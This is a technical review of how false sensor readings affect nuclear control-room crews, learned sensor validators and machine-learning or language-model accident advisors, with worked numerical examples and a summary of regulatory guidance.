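Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, gave crews a similar leak and much more time to find it. The crews had four or five members and worked on the training simulators of two American plants. In one exercise, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew followed the procedure by opening and closing the pressurizer's relief valve. The valve then leaked while its indicator showed it closed, and the procedures did not help the crew find the leak.

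Five of the eight crews analysed at the first plant identified the leak, most of them only after the tank that collects the valve's discharge had started to fill or had burst. Falling pressure had been visible earlier, but the crews were cooling the plant at the time, which also lowers the pressure, so they could attribute the fall to the cooling. Four of the five crews decided to close the block valve. The leader of the fifth worried that it might not open again if they needed it.

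One crew did better and stopped the leak before the tank burst. When the pressurizer's level rose sharply while its pressure fell, the crew looked for a single cause of both, suspected the relief valve, and closed the block valve partly to test the idea. Another crew saw the same signs but explained them separately, suspecting a failed pump seal for some of them, and never found the leak. More readings would not have helped this crew much, because it already had the evidence but failed to connect it.

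Some analysts describe this kind of reasoning with Bayes' rule. Kim and Seong proposed a model in 2006 in which operators assign probabilities to the possible states of the plant and revise them with each indication. To apply such a model to the leaking valve, again with invented numbers, suppose operators think that a relief valve fails to close fully one time in 50 and that a leaking valve reads closed one time in 20.

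| Evidence so far | How much likelier if the valve leaks | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Valve reads closed | 1/20 as likely | 0.1% |
| Pressure falls during cooling | Equally likely | 0.1% |
| Level rises while pressure falls | 30 times | 3% |
| Discharge tank bursts | 50 times | 60% |

The calculation reproduces the delay without assuming that anyone was careless. It also shows where training could help. If operators knew that a slightly open valve reads closed half the time, the probability would reach 23 percent before the tank burst, and closing the block valve has few drawbacks.

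An analyst can use the model to calculate how likely a crew is to believe a false reading, given what else the crew can see. The model must count two indications from one transmitter as a single piece of evidence.

Real crews also reason less thoroughly than a program. Roth and colleagues describe an earlier comparison between human crews and an artificial intelligence program that the NRC commissioned to simulate how operators think. The program noticed disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more fully. The people reasoned in much the same way, but mainly when the procedures left them time. A model with perfect arithmetic and unlimited attention will therefore tend to overstate how well crews detect false readings.

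### Crews given wrong instructions

An experiment on the last step of the chain would give crews wrong advice from a computer and count how many followed it. The closest equivalent in Roth and colleagues' exercises was a wrong instruction in a written procedure.

One such instruction was a misprint. It directed the crew to the tube rupture procedure if no steam line showed high radiation, which is the reverse of what it should have done. One crew leader saw that a truthful answer would lead him to the wrong procedure, told the shift supervisor that he wanted to deviate, and continued with the right one. In another exercise at the same plant, crews restored the water supply to the steam generators and then returned to a procedure whose steps would have cut it off again. Most recognised that those steps did not fit and refused to follow them.

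The crews did not always act so independently. At the first plant, a written caution allowed operators to start emergency injection at their own discretion if conditions got worse. Conditions did get worse, but six of the eight crews said afterwards that they could not act until the plant met an explicit criterion in the procedure. Operators who feel bound in this way might welcome a computer's definite recommendation as the criterion they were waiting for.

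The crews that rejected wrong instructions did so because they already understood the state of the plant. The leader who caught the misprint knew from his instruments that no tube had ruptured. If a false radiation reading had supported the instruction, he would have had much less reason to object. Crews can therefore catch a wrong rule in an aid's program more easily than a wrong input that also appears on the panel, and an experiment that tests only wrong rules would overstate how good a safeguard the crew is.

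## Can a model learned from data validate sensors?

Operators have little chance of catching a false reading that appears on both the aid and the panel, so a program has to check the readings first. Physical models can do this, but an engineer must write and tune equations for each part of the plant. A learned validator is instead a model fitted to the plant's own past data. It predicts what each sensor should read and flags readings that differ from its predictions.

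### A histogram of past plant states

Holbert and Upadhyaya's integrated system of 1990 included an early check learned from data. The system ran several validation modules side by side, some established and some new. Each module gave every signal a confidence factor, using fuzzy logic so that a signal could count as partly valid. A program called the system executive then combined the modules' results into a final judgment on each signal.

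One of the new modules was the process hypercube, which *Multi-dimensional process hypercube for signal validation* (1989) describes as a joint histogram of process conditions. A joint histogram counts how often several quantities fell into each combination of ranges, so each of its cells stands for one state of the plant. The program fills in the counts beforehand from past data. Upadhyaya (1989) points out in *Signal Validation for Nuclear Power Plants* that storing counts instead of readings lets the program learn from any amount of data without needing more memory.

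Suppose that the records of a small, invented plant contain only three states, with each signal given as a percentage of its full-power value:

| State | Reactor power | Steam flow | Feedwater flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Now the sensors read 100 for power, 100 for steam flow and 80 for feedwater flow. No stored state matches all three, so the program checks for a single wrong signal by leaving out each one in turn. Without the feedwater reading, the other two match state C. Leaving out either of the other readings gives no match. The program therefore flags the feedwater meter as probably faulty.

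If the program has to classify many signals as wrong, it reports that the process itself is abnormal. This rule is sensible for a large upset, but a failing feedwater pump could also produce readings of 100, 100 and 80 at first, before the power and steam flow had time to change. The program would then treat the first sign of trouble as a fault in a working meter.

The size of the cells depends on how precisely the engineers want to define a state. With 20 ranges per signal, three signals give 8,000 cells and ten signals give about 10 trillion. A year of readings taken once a second fills at most 32 million cells, so with ten signals nearly all of them stay empty. Most of the empty cells represent physically impossible combinations, but some represent states that the plant can reach and has not reached yet.

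The Tennessee engineers tested the hypercube and the whole system on operating data from a commercial pressurized water reactor and from Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho.

### Predicting each sensor from all of them

Later learned validators calculate a value for each sensor instead of looking for a match. Demand for them came partly from plants with too few similar sensors to compare. In the early 1990s EPRI developed a program that averaged the readings of redundant sensors and gave less weight to any that disagreed with the others. The program performed poorly on the steam and feedwater side of the plant, where redundant sensors are scarce, according to *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which Hines and colleagues at the University of Tennessee wrote for the NRC. Most plants that had used the program moved on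 to models that relate different kinds of sensors.

Kernel regression is the simplest of these models to follow. It keeps a set of past states and compares each new set of readings with all of them. First it calculates the distance d from the new readings to each stored state, by squaring the difference for each sensor, adding the squares and taking the square root. Then it gives each stored state a weight

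w = exp(−d² / 2h²)

so that near states count for much more than distant ones. The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, it takes the weighted average of the stored states, which gives a prediction for every sensor at once.

This example uses the three stored states above, with h = 10. The plant is running steadily at 90 percent, but the feedwater meter has drifted up to 96.

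| Stored state | Weight with readings 90, 90, 90 | Weight with readings 90, 90, 96 |
|---|---|---|
| A (80) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| B (90) | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| C (100) | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Before the drift, the weights of A and C balance and the model predicts 90 for each sensor. After it, the prediction is

(0.10 × 80 + 0.84 × 90 + 0.34 × 100) ÷ (0.10 + 0.84 + 0.34) = 91.9.

The feedwater meter reads 4.1 points above its prediction, so the model has correctly identified the faulty sensor. But the predictions for power and steam flow have also risen to 91.9, so those two healthy sensors appear to read 1.9 points low. Engineers call it spillover when one bad input shifts the predictions for working sensors. With an alarm limit of 1.5 points, the program would flag all three sensors.

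The drift also hides part of itself. The feedwater prediction moved 1.9 points towards a drift of 6, a fraction of 0.31, which the NRC review calls the auto-sensitivity. The gap between reading and prediction is then only 69 percent of the true error. To exceed a limit of 3 points, the meter has to drift by

3 ÷ (1 − 0.31) = 4.3 points.

If the auto-sensitivity were 1, the prediction would follow the faulty sensor exactly and the program could never detect the drift.

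Adding related sensors reduces both effects. If the invented plant's records held closely spaced states over a wide range of power, the prediction would be almost the plain average of the readings. A 6-point drift in one sensor would then shift the prediction by about 2 points with three sensors and about 0.6 with ten. But engineers can't include every signal in the plant, because irrelevant ones make the predictions more variable. Models commonly have fewer than 30 signals, according to the first volume of the NRC review.

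The bandwidth h also affects the prediction. If h is very small, the prediction depends on one or two stored states and jumps between them. If h is very large, all the weights become equal and the model predicts 90 even when the plant is at 100.

An autoassociative neural network, which is trained to reproduce its own inputs, does the same job with fitted weights instead of stored states. Such a network could copy every reading to the output, including bad ones, so designers add a bottleneck, a layer with fewer units than there are sensors. If one underlying relationship governs four sensors, a bottleneck of one unit can represent that relationship but not four independent errors. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error on past data. It should stop when the error on a separate set of data begins to rise, because from then on the network is fitting noise.

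Like other checks across different kinds of sensors, these models can catch some common-mode failures. In 1987, oil leaked from a group of pressure transmitters at Millstone 3, and they all drifted in the same direction. A model that also used temperatures and flows might have exposed the drift. These models can't catch the failure if all the inputs drift together. In the invented plant, readings of 96, 96 and 96 give a prediction of 95.5, so the drift looks like an ordinary increase in power.

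### States missing from the records

Like the hypercube, the kernel model cannot distinguish a failed feedwater meter from a failed pump when the readings are 100, 100 and 80, because the records contain neither event. In both cases it predicts 93.1 for all three sensors, so the meter appears to read 13 points low. If the pump has failed and the program replaces the 80 with 93, an aid that uses the data will miss most of the loss of feedwater.

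A program can at least recognise that the state is unfamiliar. In this case no stored state is close, so the three weights add up to 0.38, compared with 1.45 when the plant was healthy at 90 percent. The program could withhold its predictions whenever the total falls below some limit. The operator would know that the model does not apply, but not whether the fault is in a sensor or a pump.

In a severe accident, kernel regression errs toward the range of its training data, because it predicts a weighted average of stored values, which always lies between the lowest and the highest. If the hot leg never exceeded 610°F in the training data, the model cannot predict more than 610°F, and it would have marked the true readings above 700°F at Three Mile Island as at least 90 degrees too high. The limits of a learned model depend on what happened to be in the records, whereas an engineer can list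 in advance the conditions that a heat balance needs.

Results from Palo Verde, a nuclear station in Arizona, show both kinds of departure. Its software used the multivariate state estimation technique, a close relative of kernel regression from Argonne National Laboratory. According to the NRC review, the software detected a failed hot-leg temperature sensor and a failed seal on a reactor coolant pump. Both detections were useful, but the first called for a new sensor and the second for work on the pump. Staff can investigate whether the sensor or the equipment has failed, but a crew in the first minutes of an accident may not have time to do so.

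Engineers can add simulated accidents to the training data. The model can then recognise those accidents to the extent that the simulation is accurate, but an accident that nobody simulated will still look like a set of faulty sensors.

### What regulators accepted

Regulators have considered learned validators mainly for deciding when a technician needs to recalibrate an instrument, which is a less demanding use. US plants traditionally calibrated their safety-related instruments by hand at every refuelling outage. The NRC review reports that this involved 50 to 150 channels per plant and cost $900 to $2,000 per channel, and that fewer than 5 percent of the channels needed any correction. Technicians can also introduce errors when they handle good instruments.

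In 1998 EPRI asked the NRC to accept on-line monitoring as grounds for extending the calibration interval to as much as eight years. Technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group every fuel cycle. With four sensors and an 18-month cycle, they would calibrate each sensor every six years, or sooner if monitoring showed that it had drifted.

The NRC staff objected that the method checks an instrument only at the values where the plant normally runs, not at the value where the instrument must trigger a shutdown. The predictions were also less accurate than the reference instruments that technicians use, and nobody could trace their accuracy to a national standard. Technicians would also visit less often, so they would have fewer chances to notice physical damage.

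The staff nevertheless accepted the general concept in July 2000. They concluded that, taken as a whole, monitoring gives more assurance than one calibration per outage. A sensor that fails a week after a manual calibration can otherwise go unnoticed for most of the cycle. They endorsed no particular algorithm and attached 14 requirements, to be met by each plant in its own licence amendment. Several bear directly on the weaknesses of learned models:

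- The algorithm must distinguish a real change in the process from instrument drift, or the plant must have administrative procedures that make up for this.
- The plant must account for all the uncertainty in the predictions, and show with high confidence that an accepted sensor has drifted no further than its safety calculations allow.
- The plant must exclude instruments that normally sit at the very bottom or top of their range, unless it can justify including them.
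- Staff must test the software with known signals before each scheduled check.

The requirement about instruments at the end of their range shows how much calibration monitoring differs from validation in an accident. A flow meter on an emergency pump reads zero for years, so its records give almost no information about how it will behave at full flow. The same is true of many instruments that a crew would need most. "On-line" in this field means only that the data come from a running plant. A computer may analyse them weeks later, and engineers often leave out periods when conditions were changing.

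If the checks are three months apart, the plant must leave room for drift between them. With an 18-month drift allowance and a constant rate of drift, the alarm limit can be at most 15/18 of that allowance. Such checks work for a transmitter whose calibration drifts over months, but not for one that loses power ten seconds into an accident. Monitoring makes it more likely that the instruments are sound when an accident begins, but the crew can't use it to decide which readings to believe afterwards.

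The NRC review also records that, as of 2007, the agency considered neural networks "inherently nondeterministic" and not predictable enough for sensor calibration monitoring. A trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. But training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same records can differ, which makes it harder to approve the method once and for all.

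US utilities made little use of the 2000 approval. The industry found a few of the requirements too restrictive and expensive, according to the Department of Energy's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, an abstract for a project led by the instrumentation company Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS). The French utility EDF and the British plant Sizewell B adopted on-line monitoring, but both used forms of averaging, which are easier to explain to a regulator than a learned model.

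AMS submitted its own method in July 2020, and the NRC approved it in August 2021 for pressure, level and flow transmitters. AMS says the method statistically analyses data stored in the plant computer to identify the transmitters that need a calibration check. Each plant still needs a licence amendment (Department of Energy, 2023). AMS reports approved amendments for six reactors and requests for 11 more.

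During its review, the NRC asked about records comparing the monitoring results with later manual calibrations. In a few cases, a transmitter had drifted in the non-conservative direction, which could delay a safety action. These comparisons are the best available evidence on the method because they involve real drift in working plants, but they cover only the problem that the NRC approved the method for.

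### Locating faulty sensors with attention

Newer networks can use the recent history of each signal as well as its present value. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, built one such network, an autoencoder, for PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University. Like the older autoassociative networks, it compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. They added an attention mechanism, which calculates a weight for each sensor and each second based on its contribution to the reconstruction.

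The network took in readings from four radiation monitors and two measures of reactor power, 20 seconds at a time. Vasili and colleagues trained it on ten normal runs of the reactor, about 50,000 seconds in all. They then took 300 seconds of new recordings and falsified the radiation readings with a slow drift, a single spike, and overlapping spikes on several monitors.

In the drift test, the falsified monitor stood out, with an average weight over time of about 0.145, against 0.17 for the healthy sensors. In the single-spike test, the network misjudged the first three seconds and the last two. Vasili and colleagues report this as 95 percent accuracy, but the figure describes the timing of one artificial spike, not the share of faults detected. They do not set an alarm threshold or report how often the network would raise false alarms over months of operation.

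The weights do not reliably measure how badly a sensor has failed. In one 20-second window, a monitor that was false throughout received the highest weight, 1.91. But one that was false for only four seconds received 1.62, and one that was false for about half the window received 1.17.

When the engineers artificially raised the reading of the monitor above the reactor pool, the network treated it as abnormal if power was steady but accepted it if power was actually rising, because it had learned that radiation at the pool normally rises with power. Using this context avoids false alarms, but here it also let a false reading through. The network could also reject a true reading. Vasili and colleagues say that a high reading can mean either a faulty detector or a real release of radiation. Because the training data included only normal runs, a real release would also differ from everything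 the network had learned.

### What a proven guarantee covers

Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues (2025) limit spillover mathematically in *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees*. They train a separate recurrent network for each sensor, much as earlier engineers assigned a filter to each instrument. A recurrent network carries information from one moment to the next. Each network receives all the readings, but its output, the residual, should follow only the error in its own sensor. Because records of real faults are scarce, they add artificial errors to healthy data and train each network to reproduce the error added to its sensor.

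The structure of the networks guarantees two limits, whatever the training data. Measure the size of a fault or a residual by squaring its value at each moment, adding the squares and taking the square root. The designer chooses three positive numbers, β, γ and q, and then

change in residual from other sensors' faults ≤ √(γ/q) × size of those faults

change in residual from the sensor's own fault ≤ √(β/q) × size of that fault.

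With γ = 1, q = 100 and β = 10,000, faults in other sensors can add at most a tenth of their size to a sensor's residual. Kernel regression does not provide this limit. The limit is proportional to the fault, so a dead channel that is wrong by 50 points could still shift a healthy sensor's residual by up to 5.

The second limit does not guarantee that the network will detect a fault. It caps the change that a sensor's own fault can cause in the residual at ten times the fault's size, but it sets no minimum. A network whose output never changed would satisfy both inequalities and detect nothing. Ghanipoor and colleagues therefore call the second limit a necessary condition for sensitivity, not a sufficient one. Whether the network responds to a fault depends on its training, and only tests can show that.

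The residuals did respond to sensor errors in tests on a simulated vehicle rolling on its suspension. The vehicle had four sensors, and the networks were trained on errors in two of them. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average difference between the residuals and the true errors was between 0.004 and 0.009, for errors built from waves with amplitudes of 0.01 to 0.1. The test errors came from the same family of waves as the training errors, so the result is little evidence of how the networks would respond to a sensor that freezes or drops to mid-scale. The simulation was also unrelated to a nuclear plant.

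The proof assumes that a fault adds an error to the reading. It compares a healthy run with a faulty one that starts from the same internal network state and has otherwise identical data. Training also requires fault-free records.

The assumption that all other data stay the same would often fail in a power station. At Crystal River, for example, the control system acted on the false readings, so the sensor faults soon changed the actual power and water levels. The two limits would not cover how those changes affect the residuals. They also do not cover a stuck valve or a broken pipe, because Ghanipoor and colleagues leave faults in the process and its actuators to future work.

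## What happens to machine-learning advisors when sensors fail?

A learned validator checks sensor readings, and a learned diagnoser uses them to identify the accident. Researchers have tested how much one false reading matters by training diagnosers on sound data and then corrupting their inputs.

### One false reading in a simulated accident

In *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System*, Choi and Lee (2020) used data from a simplified simulator to train and test a recurrent network that identifies nine types of accident in a pressurized water reactor. The network followed 41 variables for 900 seconds, and Choi and Lee kept 453 of their 1,850 runs for testing. With sound readings, the network passed all 453, meaning that it ranked the true accident first at every moment from 200 seconds to the end. Under this criterion, the network may still have been right for most of a failed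 run.

Choi and Lee then corrupted one sensor at a time, starting one second into the run. The reading either stuck at zero or drifted up or down, at two or ten times the normal rate of change. They tried these five faults on seven sensors:

| Corrupted sensor | Runs diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Water level in the reactor vessel | 93.5% |
| Coolant flow | 93.2% |
| Pressurizer pressure | 93.0% |
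| Steam generator level | 87.6% |
| Cold-leg temperature | 83.1% |
| Pressure in the containment building | 68.7% |
| Radiation in the steam circuit | 60.0% |
| Average of the seven | 82.7% |

Choi and Lee attribute the lowest figure to the importance of radiation readings for recognising a ruptured steam generator tube. That can explain only part of it, because just 36 of the 453 test runs were tube ruptures. Even if all five radiation faults had caused a failure in every one of those runs, they would account for only 180 of the roughly 905 failures. The rest occurred in other accidents, perhaps because a radiation reading that drifted upward made them look like tube ruptures.

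A sensor failure can also take time to affect the output. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes a network that estimates the fuel temperature in a simulated sodium-cooled reactor from three inputs. When the developers removed one input, the estimate began to fluctuate drastically about ten seconds later. How much the estimate degraded depended on which sensor had failed.

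### Corrupted readings from a fusion experiment

In *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, Gupta (2026) added artificial sensor failures to real measurements from MAST, a British fusion experiment that ran until 2013. MAST was a tokamak, a machine that confines an extremely hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field. In a disruption, the field stops confining the plasma, which releases its energy into the walls within milliseconds. Gupta's models used 150 milliseconds of readings to predict the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds later. A sharp fall in the predicted current set off an alarm.

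Gupta tested three neural networks and a set of decision trees. An error of 1 means a forecast is no better than always predicting the average.

| Network | Error with sound data | Error with the latest readings lost | Alarms with sound data | Alarms with the last quarter lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.50 | 1.55 | 52% | 0% |
| Transformer | 0.47 | 1.14 to 1.43 | 48% | 8% |
| Convolutional | 0.53 | 0.89 to 1.41 | 60% | 46% |

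The recurrent network depended almost entirely on the latest readings. Losing readings from the first 60 percent of the period did not affect its forecasts, but losing those from the last 20 percent made them worse than useless. It then raised no alarm before any of the 50 disruptions, so an operator would have seen the same screen as with a healthy plasma. The decision trees used summary statistics such as averages and slopes, and their error rose by at most 37 percent. But Gupta could only approximate this kind of failure for the trees, and considers that figure a conservative estimate.

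In these tests, a lost reading became a zero. When Gupta replaced the zeros with each sensor's average from the training data, the recurrent network raised an alarm before all 50 disruptions. However, all 50 test runs ended in a disruption, so a constant alarm would have scored just as well, and Gupta acknowledges that the test could not measure false alarms. With half of each period lost, the same replacement made the forecasts worse, raising the error from 1.55 to 1.88.

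Holding the last good value worked better for the forecasts when the gap was short. With this method, the recurrent network's error rose by 1.7 percent when the last tenth of the period was missing and by 15 percent when the last fifth was missing. It helped little for longer gaps because the old value gave no information about what the plasma had done since.

### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

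A false diagnosis would do less harm if the program became less sure of it. Choi and Lee's network gives each accident a score z and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of accident i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(z) over all accidents).

An operator would read the largest share as the program's confidence in that diagnosis. Suppose, with invented scores, that a tube rupture gets 5, a coolant leak 2 and a broken steam pipe 0. The rupture's share is then 95 percent. If the radiation sensor sticks at zero, taking 6 points off the rupture's score and adding 2 to the leak's, the leak's share becomes 98 percent. The program now shows higher confidence in the wrong diagnosis than it did in the right one, because the formula only compares the accidents' scores with one another and does not check whether the sensor readings are correct.

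A program is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of its 90-percent diagnoses are correct. Calibration on sound data does not carry over to false data. A program that always stated 99 percent would have been almost perfectly calibrated on Choi and Lee's sound test runs, but with a faulty radiation sensor it would have been right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the stated figure to 83 percent, the average accuracy over the seven sensors, would make the program too confident about some faults and too cautious about others. Choi and Lee measured accuracy but not confidence, so their results do not show how far the network's own confidence fell.

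Another approach is out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether the input resembles the training data. It should catch a combination of readings that no training run contained. But a radiation reading of zero is normal in most accidents, so the detector has to check whether zero is consistent with the other readings. Like a learned validator, it also can't distinguish an unfamiliar accident from a broken sensor, so an unfamiliar input is a reason to withhold a diagnosis but not to correct a particular reading.

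### Repairing the input or withholding the answer

A designer can put a separate validator in front of the diagnoser. Choi and Lee had already built one. It gives a healthy sensor a consistency index of about 1 and flags any sensor whose index falls below 0.7. They compared two ways of handling a flagged sensor. The first gradually moves the last good value towards the sensor's average and reduces its influence on the network. This raised accuracy from 82.7 to 96.75 percent. The second, Missforest, uses many decision trees to estimate the missing reading from the other sensors. It brought accuracy to 100 percent and took about nine seconds.

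Both methods were given the failed sensor's identity, so the 100 percent applies only to the repair. In the earlier work, the validator took 140 seconds on average to detect a fault. If it missed one faulty radiation sensor in ten, overall accuracy for that sensor would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 percent. Choi and Lee also assumed a single faulty sensor and no operator action. They later combined detection and diagnosis in one program, described in *RNN-based integrated system for real-time sensor fault detection and fault-informed accident diagnosis* (2023).

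Replacing a rejected reading with an estimate is dangerous when the reading was true. *Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Production Based on Neural Normal Stochastic Process* (2025) warns that filling in missing readings can obscure anomalies and introduce bias. MissForest, like kernel regression, can't estimate a value outside the range of its training data, so it would replace a true reading outside that range with a less extreme one.

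Training with simulated faults is meant to stop a network from relying too heavily on one sensor. Gupta's results offer some indirect support. Two kinds of instrument were missing about 15 percent of the time in the original MAST records, and removing them completely raised every model's error by less than 20 percent. Gupta attributes this to the models having learned to treat these instruments as optional, but the instruments may matter little for predicting the current. A network learns only from the faults its designer includes, so training with readings stuck at zero may not help it with a dead channel that rests at mid-scale.

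Low confidence is a poor trigger for abstaining, or withholding the diagnosis, if a false reading can raise confidence. A program could instead repeat the diagnosis with each sensor left out in turn and abstain if the answer changes. Doing this for 41 sensors with Missforest would take about six minutes, so the program would need a faster method early in an accident. The rule would also suppress some correct diagnoses, such as a real tube rupture that only the radiation reading reveals. In that case, showing the diagnosis and naming the reading it depends on would be more useful.

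### Language models as advisors

A language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences and answer an operator's questions about it. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) used one only for this purpose in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*. A physics-based program called PRO-AID made the diagnosis, and OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, explained it.

PRO-AID uses analytic redundancy, which means it checks sensor readings against equations such as heat balances. Each fault on its list should disturb a particular set of residuals, the mismatches in those equations. In a test on a liquid-sodium loop at Argonne National Laboratory, operators added 10°C to the output of one thermocouple. About a minute later, five residuals had risen clearly above the noise, a pattern that matched only a fault in that thermocouple. The equipment and noise were real,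 but Dave and colleagues report only this one artificial fault.

GPT-4 named the right sensor, as expected, since PRO-AID had supplied the answer. Its explanations were less reliable. It described the faulty thermocouple's readings as suddenly higher and more scattered, and took this as a sign of a fault. It described a healthy thermocouple's readings as steadily rising and increasingly inconsistent, and concluded that the sensor was working normally. Both conclusions were correct, but the second hardly follows from the description. When asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 listed numbers 1 to 4 and 7 to 9. Dave and colleagues don't explain why number 5 is missing. An operator could check such an answer against PRO-AID's own list, which is a strong reason for keeping the two programs separate.

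Other designs put the readings directly into the language model's prompt. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an electrically heated model of a reactor whose operators can ask, for example, whether it is safe to increase power. Software adds the current readings and some calculated values to the question. It multiplies voltage by current to get the total power, then takes 45 percent of that as the electrical output. If the voltmeter reads 10 percent high, both power figures will also be 10 percent high but still consistent with each other, and a language model or a person could mistake that consistency for confirmation.

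A language model can also help build the diagnostic program. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes using one to turn system documents into diagnostic logic. In a case study of an auxiliary feedwater system, the method was more than 90 percent accurate in "key elements". That figure applies to reading the documents and does not measure how well the diagnosis works when sensor data are false.

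### Logs and text obey no conservation law

Engineers can check a flow reading against a mass balance, but they have no equation for checking one log entry against another. Suppose a shift log, a work order and a handover note all state that a valve is closed. If the writers of the work order and the note copied that statement from the log, the three records contain only one observation. Engineers can see on a drawing that two sensors share an amplifier, but they can't tell that a sentence was copied unless someone recorded its source.

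Text also has no error bound, unlike a thermometer reading that is off by a degree. A missing "not" reverses an instruction, as in the misprinted procedure that Roth and colleagues gave to their crews.

A program can check some statements by working out what they imply for the sensors. If the log records a valve as closed, the flow beyond it should be zero, so a reading of 40 kilograms a second means that the log or the meter is wrong. Other statements, such as "technician inspected the transmitter and found it sound", don't imply any particular reading. True statements can also mislead. Operators at Three Mile Island knew that a valve had been leaking before the accident, and they used this to explain away the hot pipe beyond it. A language model given the maintenance records could have explained it the same way.

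### Redundancy that a model does not use

Missforest achieved its perfect score by calculating the missing radiation reading from the other sensors, so its estimate added no new information about the plant. The other readings must therefore have been enough to identify every accident in the test, and the original network failed because it relied too much on the radiation reading. Such redundancy may be easier to find in a simplified simulator than in a real plant, where noise obscures the relationships between readings.

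Gupta found a similar effect with real data, where removing the plasma current measurement raised the models' errors by 28 to 140 percent. Yet the current can also be calculated from magnetic sensors around the plasma, using Ampère's law. According to Gupta, engineers at another tokamak, Alcator C-Mod, did this when their main current sensor failed, and their disruption predictor detected as many disruptions as before. Training on sound data does little to teach a model this substitute, because the direct measurement is always available. Redundancy can still protect learned advisors, but a designer has to build it in or train for it.

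The redundant sources must also be independent. In 300 MAST runs, Gupta found that data from two instruments were always missing for exactly the same share of the time, because one trigger started both recordings. Adding a second advisor does not solve this problem if it was trained on the same simulator and reads the same sensors.

### Error bounds, data labels and refusal

With three sensors and an error bound of 0.4°C, an engineer using the pairwise test of the 1980s could guarantee catching any single drift of more than 1.2°C. Error bounds still work this way for a validator placed in front of a learned advisor, but it is much harder to work out how errors within those bounds affect the diagnosis. Testing a network on every combination of 41 sensors at the top or bottom of their bounds would take about 2 trillion runs, and might still miss a worst case between those extremes. A language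 model receives "60 bar, plus or minus 1" as ordinary prompt text, and nothing forces it to take the margin into account.

Labels for data quality carry over more easily, because a designer can feed them to the network as extra inputs. Choi and Lee's validator gives the network a 1 for a good sensor and a 0 for a bad one. This scheme is cruder than the one in the NRC's 1984 guidelines, which had a third class for unvalidated readings. A sensor with a consistency index of 0.71 counts as fully sound, and one at 0.69 counts as missing. A crude label still helps, because a network that receives only a zero cannot distinguish a lost signal from a true zero. Gupta recommends training models to make that distinction. The crew needs the label too, because a diagnosis of "tube rupture" means something different if the program estimated the radiation reading.

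A network of this kind has no built-in way to decline to diagnose. The parity-space program could report that no two readings agreed, but Choi and Lee's formula always divides 100 percent among the nine accidents, with no share for "none of these" or "cannot tell". A language model can decline in words, but instructing it to do so doesn't guarantee that it will. It is safer to have a conventional program check the inputs first and withhold the question when too few readings agree.

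### When someone falsifies the data

Using error bounds means assuming that faults do not adapt to the check, which is reasonable for a leaking pipe or an ageing amplifier. But a person falsifying data can stay within the limits if they know them, and if they can change several readings together, they can keep the readings consistent so that the parity vector stays near zero.

When an intruder may have altered the sensor data, agreement among several gauges is weaker evidence that the readings are correct, because an intruder who can alter one gauge may be able to alter the others with little extra effort. Out-of-distribution detection is no more reliable, because false data copied from a normal day will resemble the data the model was trained on.

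The most useful protection is a measurement that reaches the crew by a separate route, such as a gauge with its own wiring, and a record of where each value came from. Developers can also train a model on falsified data, but an intruder may use an attack the training data did not include. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has set up a research project on the computer security of nuclear AI, with data manipulation among the risks.

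### What regulators ask about input data

The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the agency was also considering more concise requirements. The NRC's recent web pages call AI "super intelligence", a change that its *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes to an executive order of September 2026.

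The NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which uses a control-room advisor as one of its examples. The regulators suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs. They also recommend diverse and redundant systems, careful data validation, and continuous monitoring for changes that make the training data out of date. They state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. A risk analyst therefore has no established figure for how often a false reading would lead such an advisor to give wrong advice. The regulators state that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.

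The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), which is non-binding expert advice, calls for rigorous validation of sensor data and for monitoring or periodic checks of calibration when a program makes decisions in near real time. It recommends testing inputs for conditions outside the training data. If a model proves unreliable over some range of operation, the designer can block its use there or alert operators to take control. It also notes that the performance of language applications may be harder to assess than that of programs analysing instrument data.

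More specific standards may follow. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators and companies together to examine an AI program that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, their report proposed a group to write guidance on safety limits, uncertainty and validation.

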